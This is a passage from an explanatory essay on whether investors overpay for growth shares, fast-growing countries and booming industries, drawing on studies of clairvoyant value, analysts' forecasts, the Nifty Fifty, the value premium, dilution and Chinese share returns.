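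The main questions were hypothetical, and good answers earned no reward. But Andre and colleagues got a similar result in another study, which used real news and paid households for accurate forecasts. They don't claim to know who is right about the market, though they cite research finding that earnings news no longer predicts later returns on large companies' shares.

Of these studies, the surveys come closest to the case of Ana and Ben. Participants had accurate information about the company's prospects but misjudged what those prospects were worth to a new buyer. This mistake alone doesn't lose money, because a buyer who pays a fair price can still expect a normal return. Buyers overpay when enough of them reason this way to push the price too high, and a survey of beliefs cannot show how often that happens. But a German household survey suggests who would be buying at such times. People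 who reasoned directly from profits to returns were also more likely to expect shares to do well after prices had risen.

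## Did highly priced companies grow as much as their prices assumed?

Researchers can measure how often buyers overpay for good companies by comparing old share prices with the companies' later results. American stock market databases have both for thousands of companies, going back more than half a century.

Most studies begin by sorting companies by their share price relative to current profits, sales or assets. Shares with a high ratio are called growth shares, and those with a low ratio are called value shares. If prices are fair, they already reflect the better prospects of growth companies, so both kinds of share should return about the same. If growth shares keep returning less, their buyers either overpaid or accepted a lower return for another reason, such as lower risk.

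### What General Motors turned out to be worth

Williams valued a share by forecasting its dividends and discounting them. Years later, anyone can repeat the calculation with the dividends the company actually paid. The economist William Sharpe called the result clairvoyant value, because only a clairvoyant could have known it at the time. Arnott, Li and Sherrerd (2009), in *Clairvoyant Value and the Value Effect*, calculated it for American companies from the end of 1956. They discounted every later payment to shareholders back to that date, then added the discounted share price on the last date in their data to represent all payments after it.

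General Motors was the most valuable company on the American market at the end of 1956, and its shares cost $44. By the end of 2007, each share had paid $206 in dividends and sold for $67. Arnott and colleagues discounted these amounts at 10.5% a year, the return on the S&P 500 over the same 51 years. At that rate, the $67 was worth about 40 cents in 1956, and the dividends and final price together were worth $33.69, so the buyer had paid about 30% too much.

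The answer changes with the amount of hindsight:

| Clairvoyant value calculated up to | Value in 1956 of one share |
|---|---|
| 1965 | $58.29 |
| 1966 | $42.19 |
| 1976 | $38 |
| 1986 and 1996 | Under $35 |
| 2007 | $33.69 |

A share's clairvoyant value is its worth calculated in hindsight from the dividends it paid and its final price. By this measure, General Motors looked in 1965 to have been a bargain at its 1956 price. But well over half of a ten-year clairvoyant value comes from the final share price, which is itself a forecast and can be wrong. By 2007, dividends made up 98.8% of General Motors' value, so later events could hardly change it. By contrast, even after 51 years, 37% of General Electric's value still depended on its 2007 share price.

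Bad luck also looks like overpaying when a price is compared with clairvoyant value. Nobody in 1956 could have foreseen the troubles that hit General Motors from the 1980s, so $44 may have been a fair price. The chemical company DuPont turned out to be worth only 49% of its 1956 price, while Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of Exxon Mobil, was a much better purchase. Over hundreds of companies, such surprises should roughly cancel out.

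The method shows which shares were too expensive relative to others, but it cannot show whether the market as a whole was too expensive. The discount rate is the market's later return, so the clairvoyant values of all the companies add up to roughly what the market was worth in 1956.

### Right about the companies, wrong about the premium

To test investors' judgement, Arnott and colleagues calculated each company's share of the total market value, economic size and clairvoyant value of all companies. They measured economic size as an average of sales, cash flow, dividends and book value (assets minus debts, according to the accounts).

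Suppose a company accounts for 1% of the economic size of all companies but 2% of their market value. Investors are paying a premium of one percentage point because they expect it to do better than its size suggests. If it turns out to account for 1.5% of clairvoyant value, they were right to expect more from it, but only half the premium was justified. Across all companies, the relationship is:

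clairvoyant share − size share = b × (market share − size share) + chance

In the example, b is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the premium was right on average, and a value of 0 would mean investors could not tell good companies from bad ones.

Among the 415 companies with data for 1956, those with higher premiums did deliver more to shareholders afterwards. But investors had paid about 50% more of a premium for growth shares than a clairvoyant would have. In the companion study, Arnott, Li and Sherrerd (2009), in *Clairvoyant Value II*, ran the same test from every year, using the 1,000 largest companies. In all 51 years, investors had put higher prices on the companies that went on to do better. They had nearly always put them too high:

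| Hindsight | Justified part of the premium, on average | Starting years in which the premium was too small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 7 of 42 |
| 20 years | 73% | Only in 1964–1966 |
| To 2007, at least 20 years | About half | None |

Judged with the longest hindsight, investors had therefore paid twice the fair premium for growth shares, which is less than twice the fair price. Growth shares normally sold at about twice the earnings multiple of value shares. The study measures premiums on a logarithmic scale, where half of that premium corresponds to a fair multiple about 1.4 times that of value shares. So growth shares cost roughly 40% too much compared with value shares. If an overpricing of that size disappeared over twenty years, it would reduce the buyer's return by about 1.7 percentage points a year.

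The multiple of growth shares ranged from 1.6 times that of value shares in the late 1970s to 3.3 times at the end of 1999. Growth shares usually did worse after this premium was large and better after it was small. For seven starting years, the premium looked too small ten years later, and four of those years were 1988 to 1991. Their ten-year periods ended between 1998 and 2001, when the prices of growth shares were high or had only just begun to fall, so some of these premiums may look too small because investors were overpaying again.

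Two features of the test make its results look stronger than they are. A share that was overpriced in 1956 was probably still overpriced in 1957 and 1966, so the 51 starting years provide far fewer than 51 independent tests. The calculations with the longest hindsight also all stop at the end of 2007, just after value shares had outperformed for seven years in a row. Arnott and colleagues report similar results for ten-year and twenty-year periods with different final dates, which makes the second problem less serious.

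The measure of growth is also unusual, because a company can score highly on it without growing. A company that owns a famous brand may have few assets and modest sales for its profits. Even if it never grew, its price and its payments to shareholders would both be high relative to its size. Some of investors' apparent skill in picking companies may therefore be skill in recognising ones that are already very profitable.

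### Would a lower required return justify the prices?

When Arnott and colleagues tried a second discount rate, higher for shares that move more with the market, the gap between actual and fair premiums grew. But the prices could still have been fair if investors accepted a much lower return on growth shares for some other reason.

*Clairvoyant Discount Rates* (Arnott, Li and Warren, 2013) took the share price as given and calculated the annual return a buyer earned. Someone who bought General Motors at $46.25 at the end of 1955, spent the dividends and held the shares until the 2009 bankruptcy earned 7.54% a year. The price was fair for a buyer who would have accepted that return, but too high for one who wanted 10.5%.

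They did this for all American shares with usable data, bought at the end of each year from 1955 to 2001. They sorted the shares by price relative to book value and averaged the returns within each fifth:

| Period held | Average share in the most expensive fifth | Average share in the cheapest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.98% a year | 10.75% a year |
| 20 years | 6.75% | 10.98% |
| Up to 2011 | 5.01% | 8.37% |

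Ten-year government bonds paid 7.19% a year on average at the time of purchase, and short-term government debt earned 5.53%. The prices were fair only if buyers of growth shares knowingly accepted a lower return than they could get from the government. Bad luck at individual companies cannot explain the low returns, because the averages cover many companies and the sorting uses only information buyers had at the time.

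A group of shares can earn a higher annual return than the average of its members' annual returns. Arnott and colleagues give the example of two $1 shares held for twenty years, one returning nothing and the other 10% a year. The average return is 5% a year, but the pair grows from $2 to $7.73, or 7% a year, because the winner's gains compound. Returns on growth shares in small companies varied especially widely, and a few enormous winners meant that an investor who owned all of them did much better than the average suggests. Bessembinder's record of American shares shows the same pattern over a century. An investor who bought one or two growth shares probably did badly. One who bought hundreds earned more, but still less than an investor who bought hundreds of value shares.

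Arnott and colleagues concede that their results do not strictly contradict an efficient market, one in which prices make the best use of available information, because the returns investors require could differ between companies by as much as the results imply. They find this hard to believe, and think it more likely that buyers of growth shares overpaid or were hoping for a rare, very large gain.

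They also had a business reason to reach that conclusion. Robert Arnott founded the investment firm Research Affiliates, where Li and Sherrerd also worked. Its trademarked Fundamental Index weights companies by sales, cash flow, book value and dividends instead of market value. The 2009 studies use the same four figures to measure economic size, and the companion study reports that a portfolio weighted this way beat one weighted by market value. The data come from standard academic databases, so others can check the calculations, but Arnott, Li and Sherrerd chose the period, the discount rates and the measure of size.

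### The companies that analysts liked best

Clairvoyant value shows that growth shares were overpriced in hindsight, but not what buyers expected. Analysts' published forecasts are a closer record of those expectations. In 1996 the economist Rafael La Porta found that, from 1982 to 1991, shares in the companies with the highest forecast growth returned about 20 percentage points a year less than those with the lowest. Bordalo, La Porta and colleagues added more than twenty years of data.

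"Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns" (2019) sorted companies into ten groups each December from 1981 to 2015 by the growth that analysts forecast for earnings per share over the next three to five years. The average forecast was 38% a year in the top group and 4% in the bottom one. In the following year the top group returned 3% on average and the bottom group 15%, a smaller gap than La Porta's 1996 study had found.

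Analysts had good reason to be optimistic about the top group, whose earnings per share had risen 56% over the previous three years while the bottom group's had fallen 8%. But over the next three years, the top group's earnings grew less than 10% a year, from 16 to 21 cents a share. Analysts then lowered their forecasts for the group, most sharply in the first year.

These buyers overpaid because their growth forecasts were wrong, so they are not examples of investors who overpaid for a correct forecast. They may have been right to expect good results, but the growth they paid for was several times what they got. This explanation assumes that investors believed the analysts, and share prices around the companies' quarterly earnings reports suggest that they did. Before the analysts became so optimistic, the top group's shares had tended to beat the market in the days around each report. Afterwards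 they lagged it, which would not have happened if investors had privately expected the slowdown.

Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan had found a similar pattern in a 2002 study of reactions to earnings news. Growth shares fell much further after disappointing earnings, even slightly disappointing ones, than they rose after good surprises. Growth shares should be somewhat more sensitive to news, because in the Gordon formula a change in expected growth moves the price of a fast-growing company the most. That sensitivity alone would not lower their average return, because it also gives them larger gains from good news. The lopsided reaction suggests that investors had already priced in success. Skinner and Sloan found that this asymmetry accounted for the whole gap in returns between growth shares and others.

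Companies in the top group of Bordalo and colleagues' study had been listed for under seven years on average, and 31% were losing money. The study gives each company's return the same weight, so the results reflect young, small companies more than large, famous ones. The difference in returns is only moderately significant statistically, and it is no longer significant after adjusting for the generally higher returns of profitable companies. Market risk makes the difference harder to explain, because shares in the top group moved more with the market and did worse when it fell.

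### How long fast growth lasts

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied how often American companies kept up the fast growth that a high multiple requires. Few did, and companies whose earnings had grown fast for several years were hardly more likely than chance to keep up that growth. Analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic and were little help in identifying the exceptions. Mauboussin and Callahan's figures show somewhat more persistence in sales, which are steadier than profits, but most companies with fast-growing sales also slowed down within a few years.

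At the end of 1999, shares with earnings multiples of around 100 or more made up 11.9% of the value of the American market. Chan and colleagues calculated that these companies' earnings had to grow by 17.5% a year for ten years just for buyers to break even, as in the earlier example of the $100 share.

The finding that growth hardly persists is compatible with the finding that investors in the 1,000 largest companies picked the better performers in every year. The two use different measures, and clairvoyant growth includes high profitability that continues. Picking the better companies is also easier than pricing them. An investor can correctly expect a company to outgrow its rivals over the next few years and still be wrong about how long its lead will last, which determines most of a growth share's value.

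### The Nifty Fifty

The Nifty Fifty were large American companies that professional investors favoured in the late 1960s and early 1970s, among them IBM, Coca-Cola, Kodak, Xerox and Avon. *Is It Time for a New Nifty Fifty?* in the Los Angeles Times calls them "one-decision" stocks, since the only decision was to buy them. They are a better test of overpaying than most boom shares because the companies were established and profitable, and many kept growing.

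Berkin and Lakshmanan, who work for the fund manager Bridgeway, collected figures for the 76 companies on two lists that brokers and bankers drew up at the time. These companies' earnings grew by an average of over 22% a year in the five years to 1972, compared with 4% for the S&P 500. At the end of 1972, their shares cost about 43 times earnings, compared with 18 times for the index. *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)* (Hirschey, 2001) gives average multiples of 37.3 for the Nifty Fifty and 18.2 for the market. By either measure, investors paid at least twice as much for a dollar of these companies' profit as for a dollar of the market's.

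The shares then lost about half their value in 1973 and 1974, while the index lost a little over a third. From 1973 to 1977 they returned an average of −4.4% a year, compared with 2.5% for the index. Yet the companies' earnings still tended to grow faster than those of the index, so an investor who had correctly predicted this growth lost money over those five years.

Over a longer period the shares did much better. Siegel, who later proposed the strict test for bubbles, followed the fifty companies on a list from the bank Morgan Guaranty. Wharton Magazine's *Do Growth Stocks Ultimately Justify Their Price?* reports his finding that as a group they were not overvalued relative to the market, even at their 1972 peak. When he extended the record to August 1998, the group had trailed the S&P 500 by only 0.5 percentage points a year, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Over nearly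 26 years, that lag means buyers in 1972 had paid about 12% too much.

That result came from the companies' earnings growth, which Real Investment Advice's *Are the Magnificent Seven in a Bubble?* puts at about three percentage points a year above the market's. Over 26 years, that advantage makes a company's earnings a little more than twice as large relative to the market's. This is about enough to justify a multiple twice the market's, leaving aside the smaller dividends that expensive shares pay. Investors in 1972 seem to have judged the group's prospects well, but they still had to wait decades to be paid for it.

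Returns also varied widely within the list. The cheaper half returned 14% a year, against 12.7% for the index, and no company that started above about 57 times earnings kept up with the market. Fesenmaier and Smith focused on this in their 2002 reply. As Berkin and Lakshmanan summarise it, many shares on Siegel's list had quite reasonable multiples and were perhaps not true Nifty Fifty shares. Fesenmaier and Smith added a second list, from the broker Kidder Peabody, and followed both for 29 years. Each list lagged the index somewhat. The 24 companies on both lists, the surest members of the group, lagged by more, and the shares with the highest multiples did worst.

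The two sides disagree mainly about which companies belong in the Nifty Fifty. Siegel's data and those of Fesenmaier and Smith both show that multiples of 60 or more were too high, while multiples of 25 or 30 were often fair for excellent companies. Ending in August 1998 probably also helped Siegel's case, because large growth companies were popular again by then and shares with small dividends owe most of their long-run return to the final price. Because the Nifty Fifty rose and fell together, they provide little more than a single test.

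### Risk, mistakes or taste

Growth shares have returned less than value shares, a gap economists call the value premium. *Reports of Value's Death May Be Greatly Exaggerated*, by Arnott, Harvey and colleagues, compared the 30% of American shares with the lowest prices relative to book value with the 30% that had the highest. An investor who held the cheap group from July 1963 to the end of 2006 finished with 9.6 times as much money as one who held the expensive group. Most economists accept that the premium existed but disagree about its cause.

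Eugene Fama and Kenneth French think value shares return more than growth shares because they are riskier. Cheap companies are often in trouble, and if many of them fail at the same time, perhaps in a recession, investors cannot avoid the danger by owning several of them. Investors would then demand a higher return on value shares, and growth shares would return less without anybody overpaying. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk* (1993) that value shares return more because the typical investor makes mistakes, not because they are fundamentally riskier. Israel and colleagues add a third possibility, that some investors simply like owning growth companies and will pay extra for them.

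The studies of clairvoyant value and analysts' forecasts fit the second explanation best. Buyers who knowingly accepted a low return should not have been surprised by the earnings reports, yet the prices of growth shares fell as if they were. Investors would also need an odd view of risk to value a growth share above a government bond. The risk explanation remains possible because nobody observes the returns that investors require, and because whole groups of growth shares, unlike the average growth share, did not return less than bonds.

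Prices may also have been more accurate than the value premium suggests. In 2003, Randolph Cohen, Christopher Polk and Tuomo Vuolteenaho studied why some companies have much higher prices relative to book value than others. As Arnott and colleagues summarise the result, about half of the differences reflected how profitable the companies were over the next fifteen years. Much of the rest came from expensive companies still being expensive at the end of that period, and only a small part from lower returns. By this account, expensive companies were mostly better companies, and mispricing was small.

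The two studies treat the final price differently, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with Arnott, Li and Sherrerd's finding that half the premium was undeserved. After fifteen years, a share price that is still high helps justify the original price, whereas after fifty, most of the value has to have arrived as cash. Arnott, Li and Sherrerd's own figures also fall with time, from 80% of the premium justified with ten years of hindsight to about half with the longest. Even if returns account for only a small part of the variation in prices, as Cohen and colleagues' result allows, that part can compound into large losses for the most expensive shares.

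### The years when expensive shares won

Growth shares beat value shares for more than twelve years from 2007, by far the longest such run since 1963. By August 2019, value investors had lost 39% relative to growth investors. Facebook, Apple, Netflix, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together rose nearly tenfold in value. None of them was a value share, so investors who had avoided expensive companies because of the earlier record missed those gains.

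The run might mean that investors had at last learned to price growth properly, or even that they had been pricing it too low. To find out, Arnott and colleagues split the difference in returns into three parts:

- Changes in relative prices, meaning that growth shares became more expensive compared with value shares.
- Differences in profitability between the two groups.
- Movement between groups, as when a cheap company recovers, becomes expensive and leaves the value group with a gain for its owners.

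They found little change in profitability or in movement between the groups. The rise in the relative price of growth shares explained more than all of value's shortfall. The gap between the prices of growth and value shares was wider than in only 22% of the historical record in 2007, but wider than in 97% of it in 2019. Most buyers of growth shares in 2007 therefore gained because later buyers paid even more, which leaves open whether the companies were worth those prices.

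In the same study, Arnott and colleagues estimate that, excluding changes in relative prices, value shares returned 5.1% to 6.4% a year more than growth shares before 2007, but only −0.1% to 1.3% more afterwards. They attribute the drop to bad luck, arguing that the underlying return will also look poor in any period chosen because value lost. In simulations based on the earlier record, losses as deep as those after 2007 occurred about one time in twenty. But a permanent fall in the value premium would produce the same figures, and one losing run is too little evidence to distinguish it from bad luck.

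Accounting can also make companies that invest heavily in research, software and brands look more expensive than they are, because they usually record this spending as running costs instead of assets, which lowers their book value. When Arnott and colleagues counted it as assets, the yearly gain from holding value shares instead of growth shares, measured from the 1990s on, rose from 1.7% to 3.1%. Some of the "expensive" winners had therefore been less expensive than they looked. Israel and colleagues at AQR examined the same losing run in 2020 and judged reports of value investing's death premature. Their firm, like Arnott's, earns money from the strategy.

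As of late 2026, economists still disagree about whether growth shares are overpriced or value shares are riskier. Arnott and colleagues predicted that value shares would very probably beat growth shares in the 2020s, and three years of the decade remain. Growth shares fell much further than value shares in 2022, in line with this prediction, but led the American market again in 2023 and 2024. Shares in artificial intelligence companies, many of them highly priced, were rising at the end of 2025 but fell in the autumn of 2026.

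The final share prices of the six big winners also reflect investors' forecasts. After twenty years, an American share bought in 1956 had paid out only about 60% of its clairvoyant value in cash, even though shares at that time paid dividends of over 4% a year. Today's growth companies pay out far less, so it will take even longer to learn what their shares were worth in 2007.

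## Fast-growing countries, new industries and theme funds

Picking the right growth company is hard, so many investors buy shares across a whole country or industry, or a fund built around a theme. Someone who expects China to grow can buy hundreds of Chinese companies without guessing which will succeed. But the growth still has to benefit existing shareholders, and the investor still has to buy at a reasonable price.

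### A century of economic growth

In *Triumph of the Optimists* (2002), the finance scholars Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton collected share returns for 16 countries since 1900. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, compared returns up to 2002 with the growth of economic output per person. These are eight of the countries, with both figures after inflation and dividends included in the returns:

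| Country | Yearly growth in output per person | Yearly return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Italy | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Ireland | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Sweden | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| United States | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Australia | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| South Africa (growth from 1913) | 0.9% | 6.7% |

Output per person rose more than 18-fold in Japan and about 2.5-fold in South Africa, but money invested in Japanese shares grew about 60-fold, compared with about 800-fold for South African shares.

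A correlation sums up such a comparison in one number, which is 1 if returns rise exactly in step with growth, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if returns fall exactly in step as growth rises. Ritter updated the work in 2012, and Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014) reprints the abstract. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 2019.

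| Countries | Period | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developed | 1900–2002 | −0.37 | Ritter |
| 19 developed | 1900–2011 | −0.39 | Alpha Architect |
| 21 developed | 1900–2019 | −0.31 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 15 emerging | 1988–2011 | −0.41 | Alpha Architect |
| 15 emerging | 1988–2019 | 0.19 | Hsu and colleagues |

An investor who knew in 1900 how fast each economy would grow would have gained nothing by choosing the fastest. But the negative correlations don't establish that growth is bad for shareholders. If growth and returns were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.31 about one time in six. That calculation treats the 21 countries as independent, but Hsu and colleagues point out that neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands tend to grow together. If the countries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from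 about −0.65 to 0.14, which would rule out the strong positive link that most investors in fast-growing countries are counting on. Because the countries are related, the real interval is wider.

The results for emerging markets are even less reliable. The correlation went from −0.41 to 0.19 mainly because Hsu and colleagues used a different stock index for China. Ritter had used an index made up largely of Chinese shares that foreigners could buy, which lost value on average. The new study uses shares on the mainland exchanges, which returned 4.4% a year after inflation. With the old index, the correlation would be negative again. Morningstar's *Is Economic Growth Bad for Investors?* reports a weak negative correlation across 41 countries from 1988 to 2015 and also identifies China as the outlier.

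These studies also use the growth that occurred, not the growth that investors expected. They treat a country that grew as expected the same as one that grew much faster than expected, although only the second should have given shareholders a windfall. The correlations therefore show that correctly forecasting growth didn't pay, but not whether investors had overpaid.

### Why growth can pass shareholders by

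If investors priced in growth correctly, the correlation between countries' economic growth and their stock returns should be near zero, and it should be negative only if buyers regularly pay too much. In a 2012 draft quoted in AdvisorAnalyst's *Negatively Correlated*, Ritter concluded that investors overpay for expected growth and that this loss outweighs their gains from unexpected growth. The negative correlation is weak support for his claim because it could be due to chance.

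The price in 1900 can't explain much on its own, because paying 50% too much for a share lowers the return by only about 0.4 percentage points a year over a century. High prices along the way do more harm, because reinvested dividends buy fewer shares. Ritter gives the example of a share that costs $10 and pays a $1 dividend each year. If the price stays at $10 for two years, the investor earns 10% a year. If it jumps to $100 after the first year and then falls back to $10, the investor earns only about 5.4% a year, because the first dividend bought a hundredth of a share instead of a tenth.

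Share prices also tend to rise before the economy does. *Dissecting the Long-Term Performance of the Chinese Stock Market* (Allen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) compared five-year share returns in large economies with economic growth over the next five years. The average correlation was 0.44 in developed countries and 0.38 in emerging ones. An investor who waits until rapid growth is obvious has probably missed much of the gain.

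Another reason for the missing link between economic growth and stock returns, Siegel suggested, is that the largest companies on most stock markets earn much of their profit abroad. If this were the main reason, growth should help shareholders of small companies, which depend more on their home economy. But a study summarised in *What's Growth Got to Do with It?* (Deora, 2015) found that returns and earnings growth were largely unrelated to economic growth for large, mid-sized and small companies alike.

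Ritter puts more weight on what companies do with their profits. Managers like to expand, and in a growing economy they can always find something to build. American railway, car, steel and airline companies reinvested heavily after their early years of growth and earned poor returns on the money. In the 1980s and 1990s, General Motors reinvested billions that it could have paid out to shareholders, and it later went bankrupt.

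In Hsu and colleagues' data for 15 emerging markets, mostly from 1996 to 2019, share returns had a correlation of 0.54 with growth in profit per share, against 0.27 with economic growth. The stronger link is of little help to investors, because profit per share is harder to forecast than the economy. The link is also loose. Brazil's profit per share fell by 7.2% a year, yet its shares had the best return of the 15 markets, at 9.9% a year. Three of the four researchers work for Rayliant, an investment firm that would benefit if clients chose emerging markets by companies' earnings.

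### How much dilution takes

American corporate profits have stayed at around 8% to 10% of the economy since 1929, apart from the Great Depression. Companies as a whole have therefore kept pace with economic growth, but their existing shareholders haven't. *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) measured the shortfall in two ways.

In the same 16 countries, dividends per share grew more slowly than the economy over the twentieth century. In the seven countries that escaped serious war damage, the economy grew 3.0% a year after inflation and dividends per share grew 0.7%. At those rates, the economy would grow 19-fold over a hundred years and dividends per share would only double. In the nine countries that war had damaged, the economy grew almost as fast, at 2.7% a year, but dividends per share shrank by 1.4% a year. Companies there had to raise a lot of new money to rebuild, so much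 of the recovery went to the holders of the new shares.

Bernstein and Arnott then compared the total value of the American stock market with an index of its share prices. If the total value rises tenfold while prices rise fivefold, investors must own twice as many shares as before. In symbols, where c is the growth in total value and r the growth in prices:

net dilution = (1 + c)/(1 + r) − 1

From the end of 1925 to the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices did, a difference of 2.3% a year. The average gap between economic growth and dividend growth in the peaceful countries was also 2.3% a year.

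The two methods agree partly by luck because they measure different things. Dividends can grow more slowly than profits when companies pay out a smaller part of what they earn. Ritter cites Fama and French's finding that from 1951 to 2000, American dividends per share grew 1.05% a year after inflation while earnings per share grew 2.82%. The share count avoids this problem, but it includes companies that have just joined the stock market. A new listing takes nothing from the owners of older companies, but it means that part of the economy's growth happened in a business they didn't own. To buy a part of that business, they must invest more money or sell some of their old shares.

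Dilution makes investors overpay only when they fail to allow for it and assume that dividends per share will grow as fast as the economy. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a return of 5% a year after inflation. By the Gordon formula, the share is worth $50 if dividends grow 3% a year, as fast as the economy, and about $23 if they grow 0.7%. An investor who correctly forecasts the economy's growth but uses it as the growth rate for dividends that grow only 0.7% pays more than twice what the share is worth. Bernstein and Arnott thought investors had made this mistake in the 1990s. Their data end in 2002, so we can't tell from them whether later share buybacks have slowed the dilution.

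### China

Between 2000 and 2018 the Chinese economy grew 4.8-fold after inflation, faster than any other large economy and probably faster than most investors had expected. Yet according to Allen and colleagues, one yuan invested in shares on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges at the start of 2000 was worth 1.01 yuan at the end of 2018, including dividends and adjusted for inflation. Five-year bank deposits did better. The same investment in Indian or Brazilian shares more than tripled, though those economies grew more slowly.

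Allen and colleagues also tracked companies that operate in mainland China but list their shares elsewhere, mostly in Hong Kong and New York, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and JD.com. These companies as a group returned about 344% after inflation over the same period. Some shareholders therefore did profit from China's growth, but ordinary Chinese investors could hardly buy those shares because the government restricts the movement of money abroad.

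The mainland exchanges' listing rules explain part of the difference. The government set up the exchanges partly to help state-owned companies raise money, and they made up 70% of those listed in 2000. A company had to show profits for two or three years before it could list, which kept out young companies still losing money. Many applicants seem to have inflated their profits to qualify. Their average profit fell from 13% of assets before listing to just over 6% afterwards. The exchanges rarely removed failing companies. Listed companies also invested more than similar unlisted Chinese companies and generated less cash. The poor results came mainly from the largest listed companies, while smaller ones did better.

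Investors who bought these shares because they expected China to grow were right about the country but wrong about the companies. It is harder to say whether they also overpaid. In a model by Allen and colleagues, the price could be fair because investors pay for the chance that reforms may one day make companies better run. Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, its dividends grow 2% a year without reform and 5% with it, and investors want an 8% annual return. The share is worth about $17 if reform never comes and $33 once it has. If reform has a one in ten chance of arriving each year, the fair price is about $27. A buyer at that price earns 5.7% a year instead of 8% until reform arrives. There is about a one in seven chance that it still won't have arrived after 19 years, so a long run of poor returns could be bad luck.

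In another version of the model, investors disagree about the chance of reform and only the optimists own the shares, as in Miller's account of overpricing. In a third, the government holds interest rates down, so savers settle for lower returns on shares too. Low interest rates can't fully explain the low share returns, because shares did worse than deposits that paid those rates.

Overpaying fits the data better than the other explanations. Allen and colleagues measured investor sentiment by signs of enthusiasm, such as the gains on newly listed shares. Across countries, high sentiment was followed by low returns, and sentiment explained more of the Chinese shortfall than weak management or the listing rules did. Differences in risk, interest rates or prices relative to book value could not explain the shortfall. However, these signs measure sentiment only indirectly, and China is a single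 case.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the data. Hsu and colleagues find that mainland shares returned an average of 5.5% a year after inflation from 2000 to 2019, while Allen and colleagues find a return of almost nothing up to 2018. A good year in 2019 explains only part of the difference. By either figure, shareholders earned less than they might have expected from an economy growing by over 8% a year per person.

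New share issues probably account for much of the rest. Validea's *Zweig*, a summary of a column by Jason Zweig, describes a study by Jean-François L'Her of two decades of Chinese data. More than 95% of the market's enormous growth came from issuing new shares, so the money already invested grew very little.

### Industries that grew and industries that shrank

Railways made up 63% of the value of the American stock market at the start of 1900 and about 0.2% a century later. Computing and pharmaceutical companies grew from nothing to 34% of the market by the end of 2000. An investor who foresaw both changes in 1900 might have thought they knew which shares to buy.

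Shareholder returns have not reliably followed industry growth. Ritter counts airlines, cars, computers and pharmaceuticals among the industries that grew, and railways, steel and tobacco among those that declined. Airline shareholders didn't get rich, while tobacco shareholders did very well, even after the companies agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to settle lawsuits. Returns did match growth in other cases, as IBM and the drug maker Merck rewarded their shareholders and steel companies didn't. Like Buffett, Ritter attributes these results to how well companies can keep competitors out, and he adds that employees must not take the gains.

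An industry can shrink as a share of the market and still earn its shareholders a good return, because it can pay out its profits instead of expanding. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton have since reported that after 1900, American railway shares beat both the market and the shares of the airlines and trucking companies that took their customers. Ritter, relying on a study of S&P 500 companies, puts railways among the industries whose shareholders did badly, so the result depends on the period and the companies in the index.

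Siegel's best-known example compares IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey from 1950 to 2003. IBM's sales, profits and dividends per share all grew faster, but Standard Oil returned slightly more because its shares were much cheaper relative to earnings, so reinvested dividends bought many more of them over the years. IBM's buyers still did well, and the example is only one pair of companies, chosen with hindsight.

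### After an industry's shares double

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) avoids that kind of choice by setting a rule in advance. It covers every American industry whose shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. The paper finds 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. It counts a case as a crash if the industry's shares fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

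The title refers to Fama, who, like Siegel, doubts that anybody can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood and colleagues largely agree with him about average returns. After doubling, the industries returned another 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years, which was no worse than the market. But the two-year average combines 21 cases in which the shares crashed, returning −42% on average, with 19 in which they gained an average of 46%.

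A crash became more likely as the earlier rise grew larger:

| Rise over two years, both in total and compared with the market | American industries that crashed within two years |
|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| 50% or more | 20% |
| 100% or more | 53% |
| 150% or more | 80% |

Only 15 cases reached the last row, and over the following two years their buyers earned 28 percentage points less than they would have from safe short-term debt. Results were similar in 31 other countries between 1987 and 2012, where 53 of the 107 industries that doubled then crashed, as did 67% of those that rose by 150%.

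Even investors who correctly expected a crash would have struggled to profit from it. In the American industries whose share prices doubled and then crashed, prices rose another 30% on average after doubling and peaked about half a year later. Health care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three years. An investor who sold them because they had doubled would have missed those gains.

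Booms were more likely to end in a crash when volatility rose, companies issued many new shares, price gains suddenly accelerated, or new companies' shares rose more than old ones'. In the American data, sales growth didn't distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't, although it helped somewhat abroad. An industry's shares could therefore crash whether or not its companies' sales had grown.

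The 40 cases come from a much smaller number of separate events, since four belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others to 1928 and 1929. Comparing an industry's return with the market's also hides losses they shared. The whole market returned 0% over the two years after an industry had doubled, and trailed safe short-term debt by 10 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues didn't check what investors had forecast about each industry, so we can't tell from their results how many of the buyers who lost money had been right about its future.

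### Funds that follow a theme

An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares and trades on a stock exchange like a single share. The early ones tracked the whole market and charged low fees. Later, as competition grew, fund companies began to offer funds for a single industry or theme and charged higher fees for them.

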